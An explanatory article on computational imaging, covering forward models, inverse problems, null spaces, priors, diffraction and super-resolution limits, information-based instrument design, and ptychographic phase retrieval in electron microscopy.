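# Computational imaging: getting new instruments out of existing hardware

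## How an image can be computed instead of formed by a lens

Computational imaging techniques use a computer to produce an image from measurements that need not look like a picture. Karl, Fowler and colleagues, in a 2023 history of the field, define it as making an image from measurements "wherein computation plays an integral role". Hospital CT and MRI scanners are familiar examples. A CT scanner measures how much of an X-ray beam passes through the body along many lines, and an MRI scanner picks up radio signals from the body. Neither uses a lens, and the raw data aren't recognizable as a body part. Microscopes, telescope arrays, radar and seismic surveys use the same idea. Part of the interest is economic, because a better algorithm can sometimes get more out of an existing machine when the alternative is to design, fund and build another.

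In an ordinary camera, the lens brings the light from each point of the scene to one point on the sensor, so the brightness values recorded there already form the picture. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Computational optical imaging*, describe the alternative as an encoder followed by a decoder. The optics encode information about the object in the light in a known way, and software recovers it. The raw frame "may look nothing like the desired final result", but the designer must be able to describe accurately how the hardware changes the light.

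### The forward model and the inverse problem

What the designer writes down is the forward model, the equation that predicts what the detector would record from a given object:

y = A(x) + noise

Here x is the object, written as a list of brightness values, y is the recorded data, and A represents everything the instrument does to turn x into y.

If a camera slides sideways by three pixels during an exposure, each pixel records the average of three neighboring points of the scene. A lamp of brightness 9 against a black background appears as a smear of three pixels, each of brightness 3. Opticians call the blurred spot that an instrument records for a single point of light its point spread function. Anyone who knows how the camera moved can compute what it would record from any scene, apart from the noise. Some noise is unavoidable even in a perfect sensor, because photons arrive at random.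 A pixel that should collect 100 photons will typically be off by about 10.

For an ideal lens, A leaves the scene x unchanged, so the measurement y equals x. Karl and colleagues treat the film camera as this trivial case and note that the traditional way to improve a picture was to improve the lens, which brings A closer to the ideal. In computational imaging, A can scramble the scene, and software then reverses the scrambling.

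The equation covers a wide range of instruments. *Imaging-101* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI coding agents, puts 57 tasks into this form, drawn from astronomy, biology, chemistry and materials science, earth science, medicine and physics. The tasks differ in A. In CT, A adds up how strongly the body absorbs X-rays along each line. In MRI, A is a Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of wavelike stripe patterns of every spacing and direction. The scanner measures the strength and position of these patterns, line by line, until it has enough of them. *Efficient Computing for Medical Image Acquisition and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the same equation to PET and SPECT, which follow a radioactive tracer. It attributes the differences among reconstruction algorithms to how they model A, describe the noise and solve for x.

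Solving for x means working back from the recorded data to the object. This is called the inverse problem, and the resulting image is the reconstruction. One obstacle is the size of the problem. A modest image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about a million unknowns, and A, written out as a table, has about a trillion entries. Efficient algorithms remove much of this difficulty. *A Computational and Experimental Framework for Fourier Optics in Python* (Migdal and Islegen-Wojdyla, 2026) estimates that a direct Fourier transform of a million-pixel grid takes a trillion operations, while the standard fast algorithm needs about 20 million.

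The other obstacle is that different objects can produce the same recording, which faster computers cannot fix. Suppose the sliding camera photographs a fence that repeats one white slat of brightness 9 and two black gaps. Every group of three neighbors averages 3, so the camera records 3 everywhere. A plain gray wall of brightness 3 produces the same recording. The difference between the fence and the wall lies in the camera's null space, the set of changes to an object that leave the recorded data unchanged. Even when only one object fits the recording, working backwards can magnify the noise until it swamps the answer. *Physics Matters in PnP* (2026) describes the usual remedy as confining the search to plausible objects and stabilizing the inversion.

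### Priors and regularizers

"Plausible" means that somebody has made an assumption about what objects look like. That assumption is the prior. The regularizer is the term that puts it into practice in the algorithm, as a penalty on unlikely images. Most reconstruction algorithms look for the x that makes this sum as small as possible:

½‖y − A(x)‖² + τR(x)

The first term measures how poorly a candidate image x reproduces the data. R(x) is the regularizer, and τ sets its weight.

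The fence and the wall both reproduce the data perfectly, so the first term is zero for each and the choice between them depends only on the regularizer, R. If R is the sum of squared differences between neighboring pixels, which assumes that scenes are smooth, the wall scores 0 and the fence scores 162 for every slat, so the algorithm returns the wall. R could instead be the number of pixels that are not black, which assumes that scenes are mostly empty, as a starry night sky is. Over every three pixels, the wall then scores 3 and the fence scores 1, so the algorithm returns the fence from the same data.

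*User Manual for Model-based Imaging Inverse Problem* (Wang, 2025) derives that sum from Bayes' rule. The probability of an image given the data is proportional to the probability of the data given the image, times the probability of the image before any data. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum of two terms, one for the fit and one for the prior. If the noise follows a bell curve with variance σ², the fit term becomes the squared misfit divided by 2σ². Multiplying everything by σ² gives the sum above, with τ equal to σ², so the noisier the data, the more the finished image depends on the prior assumption. In practice, people often tune τ by eye or by trial, which makes the balance less principled than the derivation suggests.

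Early regularizers were simple formulas like the smoothness penalty. They tended to blur edges because they squared the differences between neighboring pixels, which penalized sharp edges heavily. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, as Karl and colleagues recount, researchers turned to penalties that are less severe on large differences and so allow a few sharp edges. More recently, the prior has come from a neural network trained on example images, an approach called learned reconstruction. In an MRI example from the same history, a plain inverse Fourier transform of one-sixth of the usual data gave an image with a signal-to-noise ratio of 11.82 decibels. A regularizer that favors flat regions with sharp borders raised the ratio to 15.05, and a neural network that cleaned up the plain image raised it to 17.06. This ratio is calculated over the whole image, however, so an image can score well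 even if one small feature is a hallucination, a plausible detail that comes from the prior and is absent from the object.

### Why detectors lose phase

Light is a wave, and a wave at any point has a strength and a phase, its position in the cycle between crest and trough. Cameras record only the strength. *Phase Retrieval with Application to Optical Imaging* (Shechtman, 2014) explains that a light detector turns photons into an electric current, and no electronics can follow a field that oscillates about 10¹⁵ times a second. The detector's output is therefore an average over many cycles, proportional to the square of the wave's strength. X-rays oscillate about a thousand times faster, and *Regularized Newton methods for simultaneous Radon inversion and phase retrieval* (2015) notes that crystallography and electron microscopy also lose the phase.

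The loss matters because phase often carries the information the experimenter wants. A living cell in water is nearly transparent. It delays the light passing through it by a fraction of a cycle but hardly dims it, so a camera in sharp focus records almost no trace of the cell. The problem is worse for an instrument without a lens. Far from the object, the light spreads into a pattern that corresponds to the Fourier transform of the wave that left the object. A detector placed there measures the strength of each stripe pattern in the object but not its position, which is encoded in the phase. Without the positions, the patterns can't be added up into a picture. The experimenter has to recover the phase from extra measurements or from prior knowledge of the object.

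### Why a lens has a diffraction limit

A lens keeps the phase, in the sense that it bends the whole wave back into an image before any detector records it, but it loses the finest detail. Migdal and Islegen-Wojdyla describe the wave from an object as a sum of flat waves that travel in different directions, one for each stripe spacing in the object. Stripes a distance d apart send light of wavelength λ off at an angle θ given by sin θ = λ/d, so the finer the detail, the steeper the angle. Light that leaves too steeply misses the lens, and the detail it carried never reaches the image.

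The numerical aperture of a lens measures how steep an angle of light it accepts. When light falls straight onto the sample, the finest stripes the lens can pick up have a spacing equal to the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture. Lighting the sample from the side as well, at angles as steep as the lens accepts, halves that spacing. The diffraction limit, the smallest detail a lens can separate, is therefore usually given as the wavelength divided by twice the numerical aperture. The best microscope lenses have a numerical aperture of about 1.4, which requires a drop of oil between lens and sample. With green light of 550 nanometers, their limit is 550/2.8, or about 196 nanometers, which is far too coarse to show the shape of a ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, at roughly 25 nanometers across. For telescopes the limit is an angle, roughly the wavelength divided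 by the width of the mirror or dish, so radio telescopes need enormous dishes because radio wavelengths are long.

A computed image can go beyond the diffraction limit when the experimenter changes the measurement to capture information the lens would otherwise miss. Better polishing does not help, since the limit holds even for a flawless lens. Sharpening the finished picture cannot recover the missing information either. If the light that carried a detail missed the lens, any such detail in the sharpened picture came from the prior, which is the set of assumptions the software makes about the image.

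### How the field took shape

Radar engineers were computing images from echoes before the 1970s, when CT and MRI arrived, and before the practice was called computational imaging. In optics, though, the people who built imaging systems long worked separately from those who processed the pictures. Mait's *Computational Optical Sensing and Imaging at 25* follows the effort to join the two from a 1984 paper by Thomas Cathey and three co-authors, which treated gathering and processing an image as a single problem. Cheaper semiconductors made this practical in the 1990s. In 1995 Joseph van der Gracht, Edward Dowski, Cathey and a colleague put a specially shaped optical element into a camera. It blurred near and far objects in almost the same way, so one digital filter could sharpen them all, increasing the depth of field in real time.

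The first meeting on computational imaging, held in Albuquerque in November 2001, began the series now called Computational Optical Sensing and Imaging. A dedicated journal followed in 2015. Optica, the optics society that runs the meeting, held it in Seattle in August 2025 and made it part of a larger imaging congress in Maastricht in July 2026. Optica describes the field as including capabilities that conventional means cannot provide and measurements that computation makes cheaper. In *Joint feature issue in Optics Express, Applied Optics, and Biomedical Optics Express*, which introduces the journal issue that grew out of the Seattle meeting, Gao, Doblas and colleagues (2026) see the work moving from demonstrations of algorithms toward robust instruments for particular jobs. Editors are likely to be optimistic when introducing their own issue, but the range of its papers, from microscopy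 to manufacturing, suggests that the field has users as well as inventors.

### Four methods and two questions

Four examples of such instruments differ considerably in how much they rely on a prior. Ptychography steps a small beam of light, X-rays or electrons across a sample in overlapping positions, records the pattern the beam makes at each one, and computes the strength and phase of the wave leaving the sample. Single-molecule localization records thousands of frames, with only a few fluorescent molecules flashing in each, and computes the center of each blurred spot to build a map finer than the diffraction limit. The Event Horizon Telescope records radio waves at dishes scattered over the Earth and computes an image of a black hole's surroundings from the few stripe patterns that pairs of dishes can measure. Learned MRI reconstruction records only part of a normal scan, or a noisier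 scan from a weaker magnet, and computes the full image with a neural network.

A software-defined instrument is one whose new capability comes mainly from its algorithm, not from new physical parts. The word "mainly" is open to argument, since the 1995 camera needed its unusual piece of optics as much as it needed its filter. The distinction matters because of the hardware gate, a point at which research must wait for a physical instrument to be built. A biologist who has a good light microscope and needs to see something 50 nanometers wide is at a hardware gate only if no way of using that microscope, combined with computation, can supply the detail.

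Can such methods spare researchers the wait for new machines, and if so, how often? How can anyone tell whether a computed image is correct if nobody has seen the object any other way?

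## Testing whether the recorded data can answer the question

A better algorithm can replace a new machine only if the existing machine already records the detail that researchers want. The first step, before writing the algorithm, is therefore to check this with the forward model. A detail can't be recovered if it has no effect on the recorded numbers, meaning it lies in the null space, or if it changes them by less than the noise does.

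### Details that leave no trace

Suppose a scene has three pixels, of brightness x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the detector records only two sums:

y₁ = x₁ + x₂

y₂ = x₂ + x₃

A scene of brightness (2, 3, 4) gives the readings 5 and 7. Adding (1, −1, 1) turns it into (3, 2, 5), which gives the same readings because the loss in the middle pixel cancels the gain on either side. Adding the same change twice more gives (5, 0, 7), and the readings are still 5 and 7. The null space of this detector is all multiples of (1, −1, 1). Repeating the exposure a thousand times would reduce the noise in the readings but would not help to choose among these scenes.

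These data can answer some questions. The third pixel is brighter than the first by 2 in every scene that fits, since y₂ − y₁ = x₃ − x₁. The brightness of the middle pixel could be anything from 0 to 5, and even that range depends on the very safe assumption that brightness is never negative. The test therefore applies to particular questions as well as to instruments. Noise aside, the data determine a quantity if no change in the null space alters it. A third reading helps only if such a change alters that reading. The total x₁ + x₂ + x₃ would identify the scene, because adding (1, −1, 1) raises the total by 1, but a direct reading of x₃ − x₁, which the data already determine, would add nothing.

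With a million pixels, finding the null space by inspection is impractical. The standard tool is the singular value decomposition, which ranks the patterns an object can contain by how strongly the instrument transmits them. In the three-pixel example, the detector multiplies the strength of the pattern (1, 2, 1) by about 1.73, that of (1, 0, −1) by 1, and that of (1, −1, 1) by zero. For a lens, the patterns with a factor of zero are the stripes too fine for it to transmit. *Super-resolution in computational imaging* (Bertero and Boccacci, 2002) describes an infinite set of "invisible objects" built only from such stripes.

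### Details that the noise hides

A small factor is nearly as bad as zero. If the instrument passes 1% of a stripe pattern of strength 100, the pattern reaches the detector with strength 1, and the detector adds noise of, say, 1. Multiplying by 100 in software restores the pattern to 100 but also raises the noise to 100, whereas a pattern passed in full would have noise of only 1. Averaging repeated exposures reduces noise only by the square root of their number, so making up the difference takes 10,000 exposures.

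Every lens transmits some frequencies this weakly near its diffraction limit. In *What is superresolution microscopy?*, Bechhoefer (2015) works through the simple case of a slit-shaped opening. The transmitted fraction falls in a straight line from 100% for the broadest stripes to zero at the cutoff, which marks the finest stripes the lens can pick up. Restoring a pattern halfway to the cutoff only doubles the noise, and transmission doesn't fall to 1% until 99% of the cutoff. Sharpening by software, known as deconvolution, is therefore very useful for cleaning up an image as far as the diffraction limit. A regularizer limits the noise near the cutoff but makes the result there depend more on the prior.

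### Extending an image past the recorded frequencies

A lens transmits nothing beyond its cutoff frequency, but in the early 1960s Wolter and Harris pointed out that the missing frequencies can in principle be determined from the recorded ones. Real objects have a finite size, and the Fourier transform of a finite object is an analytic function, so exact knowledge of any stretch of it determines the rest. Harris concluded in 1964 that two different objects of finite size cannot have identical images, so only noise limits what a lens can resolve. His worked example separated two points at a fifth of the usual resolution distance.

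In 1955 Toraldo di Francia concluded that several objects can share an image, because an image contains a finite number of independent values and an object an infinite number. This seems to contradict the result that two different finite objects have different images in theory, but the two are compatible because the difference can be far too small for any detector to register.

The obvious way to exploit the loophole is to measure the recorded part of the spectrum, compute its slope, the slope of the slope and so on, and extend the curve with a Taylor series. Xia and Nashed (1997) call this extremely unstable, because each round of differentiation amplifies the errors in the data. In 1974 Gerchberg proposed an iterative procedure that was less sensitive to these errors, and reported resolution well beyond the diffraction limit even with noisy data. Later analysis found much tighter limits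 on the possible gain. According to Bertero and Boccacci, it depends on the signal-to-noise ratio and on the size of the object, measured in units of the resolution distance. An object about three resolution distances across, recorded with a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, allows an improvement by a factor of 2.3. The gain is insignificant for much larger objects, such as a cell 20 micrometers wide, which is about a hundred diffraction limits across.

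Their own simulation gives a fair picture of what remains possible. They placed two thin bars 9 pixels apart, closer than the 11 pixels the simulated microscope could resolve, and added noise. An algorithm that assumed only that brightness is never negative merged the bars into one blur. When they also specified that everything outside a rectangle slightly larger than the pair was black, the algorithm separated the bars.

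Collecting more light improves resolution, but slowly. The image of two dim points close together is slightly wider than the image of one brighter point, and the extra width shrinks as the square of the distance between the points. The relative noise shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of photons. Bechhoefer combines the two and finds that the smallest resolvable distance falls only as N^(−1/4). Halving it takes 16 times as many photons, and a tenfold improvement takes 10,000 times as many. This assumes that the experimenter knows the exact width of the point spread function. Without that knowledge, the distance falls only as N^(−1/8), according to an earlier calculation by Lucy that Bechhoefer cites, and halving it takes 256 times as many photons.

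### What a strong assumption can guarantee

More can be recovered if we assume that the object consists only of separate points, like stars on a black sky. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Super-Resolution* (Candès and Fernandez-Granda, 2012) considers an instrument that records every stripe pattern with up to f_c stripes across the field of view and nothing finer. The spacing of the finest stripes, 1/f_c of the field's width, corresponds to the diffraction limit. Among all the objects that reproduce the data, the paper's algorithm picks the one with the smallest total brightness, counting any negative values as positive. The paper proves that, without noise, the algorithm recovers the position and brightness of every point exactly if neighboring points are at least 2/f_c apart and f_c is at least 128. It proves the same for two-dimensional objects with real-valued brightness and points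 at least 2.38/f_c apart.

Fernandez-Granda later reduced the one-dimensional distance to 1.26/f_c in *Super-Resolution of Point Sources via Convex Programming* (2015). However, this result requires f_c to be at least 1,000, a larger minimum than before, as *A Theory of Super-Resolution from Short-Time Fourier Transform Measurements* (2015) points out. The distance cannot be reduced much further with this algorithm, since in numerical experiments it can fail once the points are closer than about 1/f_c.

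"Super-resolution" here means locating points more precisely, and the guarantee covers only points that are already farther apart than the diffraction limit. For the oil-immersion lens with a limit of 196 nanometers, the required separation of 2.38/f_c is about 470 nanometers, so the theorem doesn't help a biologist separate two molecules 50 nanometers apart. Candès and Fernandez-Granda cite earlier proofs that need no minimum distance if brightness is never negative, as is true of fluorescent light, but those proofs apply to data without noise.

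When the data are noisy, the error bound grows in proportion to the noise and to the square of the super-resolution factor, which is how many times finer the computed image is than the data alone support. Raising the factor from two to four therefore quadruples the bound. *Super-Resolution from Noisy Data* (2012) found the same quadratic growth for points that need not lie on a grid.

The guarantee fails if the points can crowd together. Candès and Fernandez-Granda took a grid of 4,096 positions and allowed points only within a run of 48 neighbors, so the object was almost entirely empty. At a super-resolution factor of four, half of the 48 independent patterns that fit into that run keep less than a ten-millionth of their strength in the recording. No method could recover them, even from a signal ten million times as strong as the noise. The guarantee therefore depends largely on the minimum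 distance between points, and assuming that the object is mostly empty is not enough.

*A mathematical theory of super-resolution and two-point resolution* argues, more optimistically, that super-resolution from a single snapshot is feasible in practice. It also notes that counting sources and locating them reliably require different distances between the sources. The feasibility claim need not conflict with the other results for a few bright, isolated points, but a crowded cell is a much harder case.

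### Adding measurements and adding assumptions

The alternative is to record other data with the same device. Ptychography records overlapping exposures, and single-molecule localization records molecules that light up in turn. The Event Horizon Telescope uses the Earth's rotation, which changes the angle and apparent distance between each pair of dishes, so each pair measures a series of stripe patterns in one night. All three methods add equations, as the reading of the total did for the three pixels.

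Lighting a sample from different angles can give an ordinary microscope more equations for reconstructing the image. Wang and colleagues describe Fourier ptychography, in which light from the side redirects fine detail into a lens that would otherwise miss it. By combining many exposures lit from different angles, researchers gave a lens with a numerical aperture of 0.4 an effective aperture of 1.6. Acquisition takes a long time, and the method works only on samples that don't fluoresce, because fluorescent molecules glow in all directions whatever the angle of the lamp. Structured illumination, which projects stripes onto the sample, works with fluorescence but normally at most doubles the resolution, because the stripes usually have to pass through the same lens as the image.

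Learned MRI reconstruction makes up for missing measurements with statistics from earlier images, which add no measurements of the patient in the scanner. Suppose each reading is the sum of two adjacent pixels, and in every earlier scene the middle pixel was the average of its neighbors. Given the readings 5 and 7, an algorithm that has learned this rule returns (2, 3, 4). If the true scene is (5, 0, 7), the readings are the same, so the algorithm still returns (2, 3, 4). The dark middle pixel is lost, and comparing the result with the readings doesn't reveal the error. A neural network applies far subtler statistics, but it also relies on them to choose among images that fit the data equally well. Shortened MRI scans do have one advantage over a lens at its resolution limit, because the frequencies they skip can lie between recorded ones. Candès and Fernandez-Granda stress that filling such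 gaps is a very different problem from extending the spectrum past its end.

Adding measurements usually adds assumptions too. Bechhoefer classifies single-molecule localization as "engineering" the prior. The center of a blurred spot gives a precise position only if the spot comes from a single molecule, so the experimenter uses a pulse of light weak enough that it rarely switches on two neighbors at once. When each spot can be treated as one molecule, the position error falls as N^(−1/2), where N is the number of photons, so a tenfold improvement takes 100 times as many photons instead of the 10,000 times it would otherwise need. Ptychography usually assumes that the sample holds still between exposures, and building up one image as the Earth rotates assumes that the source doesn't change overnight.

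But the data can often show when these assumptions fail. If two molecules glow together, their spot tends to be too bright or too wide, and if the sample moves, the overlapping exposures are inconsistent with each other. The data do not show a wrong choice within the null space.

### Estimating the information before computing an image

A null-space calculation requires a good forward model, and it shows what a recording misses but doesn't give a single number for how much information the recording contains. *Information-driven design of imaging systems* (Pinkard, Kabuli and colleagues, 2024) estimates that number from raw recordings, without reconstruction or ground truth. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much a recording reduces uncertainty about the object. Telling two equally likely objects apart takes one bit, and the three-pixel detector provides zero bits for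 telling (2, 3, 4) from (3, 2, 5).

The calculation is a subtraction:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

X is the image as it would be without noise, and Y is the recording. H(Y) measures how much the recordings vary for any reason, and H(Y|X) measures how much they vary because of noise alone. H(Y|X) is fairly easy to estimate, because the physics of photon and electronic noise is well understood. To estimate H(Y), Pinkard and colleagues fit a statistical model to some of the recordings and test how well it predicts others they held back. They tried two models based on bell curves, which took as little as 0.1 seconds to fit, and a neural network that took about 100 seconds and was more accurate. In the version they presented at NeurIPS 2025, 1,000 to 10,000 patches of about 20 by 20 pixels were enough, and the noise estimate was reliable down to about 20 photons per pixel.

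The effects of resolution and noise can be compared by measuring how many bits of information an image carries about the object. In one test, an algorithm must tell from the image whether the object is one point or two points, each half as bright. An ideal algorithm is always right if the image carries one bit, and can only guess if it carries zero. A sharp but noisy image can carry less information than a blurred but clean one, so a builder who chooses a sharper lens that collects less light may end up worse off.

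The same researchers compared their information estimates with the quality of the finished result in four fields, testing three color-filter patterns for cameras, several sets of four telescopes from the Event Horizon array, three kinds of optics for lensless cameras, and three ways of lighting white blood cells under a microscope. In each field, higher estimates generally went with better reconstructions or, for the cells, better predictions of protein levels. The researchers then had a computer adjust a random color-filter pattern to increase the estimate. Pinkard and colleagues (2026) report in a summary of the work that the resulting design matched one from the usual approach, in which engineers optimize the hardware and a neural-network decoder together. Most of this evidence comes from simulated measurements, and although the cell images were real, they had simulated noise added.

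The method is better at showing that data can't answer a question than at showing that they can. An imperfect statistical model can only make H(Y) too large, so if the noise model is correct, any error makes the estimate too high. A low estimate therefore suggests that the data are inadequate, but a high one may be partly an artifact. Imperfections in the optics probably inflated the estimate for one way of lighting the cells.

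The total also includes information that the task doesn't require. In a test with ten classes of object, recordings from lensless cameras held about a hundred times the information needed to identify the class, and the total did not predict which camera design would classify best. In an extreme case, a rare tumor would add almost nothing to an average over thousands of scans, although it may be the only thing the radiologist is looking for.

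### Choosing what to change

For a specific question, a builder can take two objects that differ only in the detail at issue, run both through the forward model, and compare the difference between the predicted recordings with the noise. Bechhoefer, following Harris, treats resolution as a decision between two such objects. The builder squares the difference at each pixel, adds up the squares, takes the square root, and divides by the typical noise in one pixel. If the noise follows a bell curve and the two objects are equally likely, the best possible algorithm picks the right object 69% of the time when the result is 1 and about 98% of the time when it is 4. The test covers only the pair that the builder thought of, so it works best alongside a calculation of the null space.

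If the difference is much larger than the noise but the current image doesn't show the detail, the problem is the algorithm, and changing it is the cheapest fix. If the difference is real but too faint, the builder can keep the instrument and collect more light, as long as the sample can survive it. If the difference is zero, the builder needs another kind of measurement. Before ordering a new device, the builder can run the same test on each way of operating the existing one (tilting the light, moving the sample, waiting for the Earth to turn).

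The biologist who needs to see something 50 nanometers wide needs detail about four times finer than the 196-nanometer limit. By the N^(−1/4) rule, that takes roughly 240 times as many photons as working at the limit. Bechhoefer puts the usual yield of a fluorescent protein in a living cell at 100 to 2,000 photons, so a new algorithm applied to the same kind of image is unlikely to be enough. That yield can be enough if the molecules light up at different times, because 100 photons from an isolated molecule locate it about ten times more finely than the width of its blurred spot. The biologist can keep the lens and the camera but needs labels that switch on and off, a suitable light source to switch them, and a sample that stays still for thousands of frames. If the sample can't meet those conditions and no other way of using the microscope can record data that answer the question, the biologist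 does need new hardware.

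## Ptychography: recovering phase from overlapping diffraction patterns

Ptychography gets finer detail from an existing microscope by moving the beam across the sample and recording many overlapping exposures. At each stop, a detector well behind the sample records a diffraction pattern, the arrangement of bright and dark areas that the wave makes after passing through. Fine detail scatters the wave at steep angles, and a detector can collect much steeper angles than a good electron or X-ray lens can. But the detector doesn't record the wave's phase, so software has to recover it.

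Walter Hoppe, an electron microscopist, introduced ptychography in 1969, mainly to work out crystal structures. By 1982 he was calling it one of his "nearly forgotten old ideas", and it revived only once computers had enough memory and speed (Guizar-Sicairos and Thibault, 2021, *Ptychography*).

### How moving the beam reveals the phase

A beam narrow enough to light only a small spot contains waves traveling in a cone of directions. If the sample contains a regular stripe pattern, part of the beam goes straight through and part leaves at an angle. Each part makes a disc on the detector, and where the two discs overlap, their waves add together.

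Suppose both waves have strength 1. Their sum gives a reading of 2 + 2 cos φ, where φ is the difference between their phases. This difference depends on where the stripes lie relative to the beam. A reading of 3 means φ is either 60° or −60°, so the stripes are offset from the beam by a sixth of their spacing, but one exposure isn't enough to tell in which direction. Moving the beam by a quarter of the stripe spacing adds a known 90° to φ. The second reading is 0.27 if φ was 60° and 3.73 if it was −60°, so the two exposures give the phase.

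A real sample contains many stripe patterns, and their discs all overlap at once. In 1992 John Rodenburg and Richard Bates worked out a direct calculation for any object, but it needed steps between exposures as small as the finest detail in the image. In 2004 Helen Faulkner and Rodenburg developed an algorithm that starts from a guess and keeps improving it, which allows much larger steps as long as neighboring exposures overlap.

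### Alternating between prediction and measurement

The forward model treats the sample as a thin sheet that dims and delays the wave passing through it:

ψⱼ(r) = P(r − rⱼ) · O(r)

Iⱼ(k) = |F[ψⱼ](k)|²

P is the probe, the wave of the beam where it meets the sample. O is the object, with a strength and a phase at every point r. Their product ψⱼ is the wave leaving the sample when the beam is at position rⱼ. F is the Fourier transform, which gives the wave at the detector, and Iⱼ(k) is the predicted intensity at detector pixel k. In the general equation y = A(x) + noise, x now stands for the object and the beam together, and y for all the diffraction patterns.

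One widely used algorithm is the extended ptychographic iterative engine, or ePIE, which Andrew Maiden and Rodenburg published in 2009. It starts with a rough object, which can be blank, and with the beam that the lens ought to produce. It then repeats five steps:

1. Multiply the current beam and object at one beam position to get ψ.
2. Take the Fourier transform of ψ to predict the wave at the detector.
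3. At every pixel, replace the predicted strength with the square root of the recorded intensity, and keep the predicted phase.
4. Transform the result back to the sample to get a corrected wave, ψ′.
5. Use the difference between ψ′ and ψ to correct the object and the beam, then move to the next position.

For example, suppose a pixel counted 100 electrons and the predicted wave there has a strength of 8 and a phase of 30°. The algorithm changes the strength to 10 and leaves the phase at 30°. At first that phase is little better than a guess. But the next beam position covers part of the same area, and a wrong phase there leads to a wrong prediction of the next pattern. Corrections from neighboring positions therefore gradually lead to phases that fit all the patterns.

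Clark and Nellist (2025), in a review of electron ptychography, write the correction in step 5 as a pair of equations, given here in slightly simpler notation:

O_new = O + b · (|P| / max|P|) · P* / (|P|² + a) · (ψ′ − ψ)

P_new = P + d · (|O| / max|O|) · O* / (|O|² + c) · (ψ′ − ψ)

Since ψ is the beam times the object, dividing a change in ψ by the beam gives the change in the object. The factor P*/(|P|² + a) does this division. P* is P with its phase reversed, and the small number a prevents division by zero where the beam is dark. The factor |P|/max|P| shrinks the correction at the dim edges of the beam, where it would be mostly noise, and b sets how much the object estimate changes at each step. The second equation updates the beam in the same way, with the beam and object swapped.

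Recovering the beam along with the object was a large practical gain, because experimenters rarely know the beam exactly. Pierre Thibault and colleagues had shown with X-rays in 2008 that this was possible. After enough passes over all the positions, both estimates usually stop changing. Nobody has proved that they settle on the right answer, though Clark and Nellist say the method works rather well in practice. A poor first guess can leave the algorithm stuck on a wrong solution, so restarting from a different guess sometimes helps.

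### Counting the readings and the unknowns

The overlap supplies the extra equations, so none of these steps uses a prior about what the sample looks like. A scan of 100 by 100 positions on a detector of 128 by 128 pixels gives about 1.6 × 10⁸ readings. If neighboring positions are nine image pixels apart, the scanned area is about 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. Each pixel has a strength and a phase, which makes about 2 × 10⁶ unknowns, and the beam adds about 33,000 more, so there are roughly 80 readings for every unknown.

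The real surplus is much smaller, because many of the readings contain little signal. Most electrons land near the center of the pattern, while the pixels at steep angles, which record the finest detail, may receive very few. Microscopists measure the dose in electrons per square ångström. An ångström (Å) is a tenth of a nanometer, a little less than the width of a typical atom. At a fairly low dose of 500 electrons/Å² and a step of 0.45 Å, each pattern contains about 100 electrons, so more than 99% of the detector's 16,384 pixels record nothing.

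### Choosing the overlap, the defocus and the slices

Guizar-Sicairos and Thibault suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the beam should illuminate every part of the sample at least twice. The rule applies when the detector pixels are small enough to record the finest detail in the diffraction pattern. If the pixels are coarser, smaller steps between beam positions can partly compensate. Researchers are still working out the exact minimum.

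Defocusing the beam widens the spot on the sample, so the experimenter can take larger steps and cover a larger area with fewer exposures. But a wider spot also makes finer ripples in the diffraction pattern, which the detector must resolve. This limits the spot's width to roughly the wavelength divided by the angle that one detector pixel covers.

*Electron ptychography achieves atomic-resolution limits set by lattice vibrations* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with typical values. The electrons had a wavelength of about 0.02 Å, and each detector pixel covered 0.823 milliradians, which allows a spot up to about 24 Å wide. The beam came to a focus some 20 nanometers above the sample and was about 9 Å wide at the surface. It moved in steps of 0.41 Å, so more than 300 beam positions covered each point on the surface. Fewer would have been enough, since the same data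 still gave a high-quality image when the researchers kept only positions about 1 Å apart.

A thick sample needs more data, because the beam spreads and scatters repeatedly as it passes through, and multiplying once by a thin sheet no longer describes this. Researchers instead model the sample as a stack of slices. The computer multiplies the wave by the first slice, calculates how it spreads on the way to the second, multiplies again, and continues to the bottom. Chen and colleagues quote an empirical formula for the maximum thickness that a single sheet can model, 1.3λ/θ², where λ is the wavelength and θ is the steepest recorded angle. In their experiment, this is about 0.9 nanometers, or only a few layers of atoms.

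Thinner slices describe the scattering better but add unknowns, since every slice is a separate image. In simulations of a crystal 20 nanometers thick, Chen and colleagues got a sharp image once the slices were thinner than about 2 nanometers, and a sharper one at 0.5 nanometers.

### From flat sheets to thick crystals

Electron microscopes stood to benefit most from ptychography. Their electrons have wavelengths of a few picometers, far smaller than an atom. But magnetic lenses distort the beam so badly at wide angles that the microscopes can use only a narrow cone of it. The standard fix is an aberration corrector, an extra stack of lenses whose distortions cancel those of the main lenses.

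*4D-STEM Ptychography for Electron-Beam-Sensitive Materials* (Li, Zhang and Han, 2022) describes a 1995 experiment that resolved columns of silicon atoms 1.36 Å apart with a microscope whose normal resolution was 4.2 Å. The calculation used in that experiment worked only for a repeating crystal. Later, researchers used the ePIE algorithm to resolve planes of gold atoms 2.36 Å apart with a microscope whose normal resolution was 12 Å.

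The big improvement came with a detector that could record both the very bright center of each pattern and the single electrons at its edge. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep sub-Ångstrom imaging of 2D materials with a high dynamic range detector*, used one to image molybdenum disulfide, a sheet three atoms thick. They kept the beam energy to 80 kiloelectronvolts (keV) because faster electrons would have knocked atoms out of the sheet. ePIE reached a resolution of 0.39 Å, compared with 0.98 Å for conventional imaging with the same lens and dose. They reported a beam current of 9.5 picoamperes and steps of 0.19 Å, but not the dose. If each exposure lasted a millisecond, as in Chen's later experiment with the same type of detector, the dose was about 1.6 million electrons per square ångström.

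Two checks support the result. In the first, the researchers stacked two sheets with a 6.8° twist, so that atoms in one sheet lay at many different distances from those in the other when seen from above. The image showed separate peaks down to a measured distance of 0.42 Å, with a 6% dip between them. The second check used a spot where one of two stacked sulfur atoms was missing. The phase there was about half that of a complete pair, as expected.

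Jiang and colleagues also simulated much lower doses. Atoms were still distinct at about 500 electrons per square ångström, and defocusing the beam gave a better image at the same dose. At 260, the atoms' shapes were distorted.

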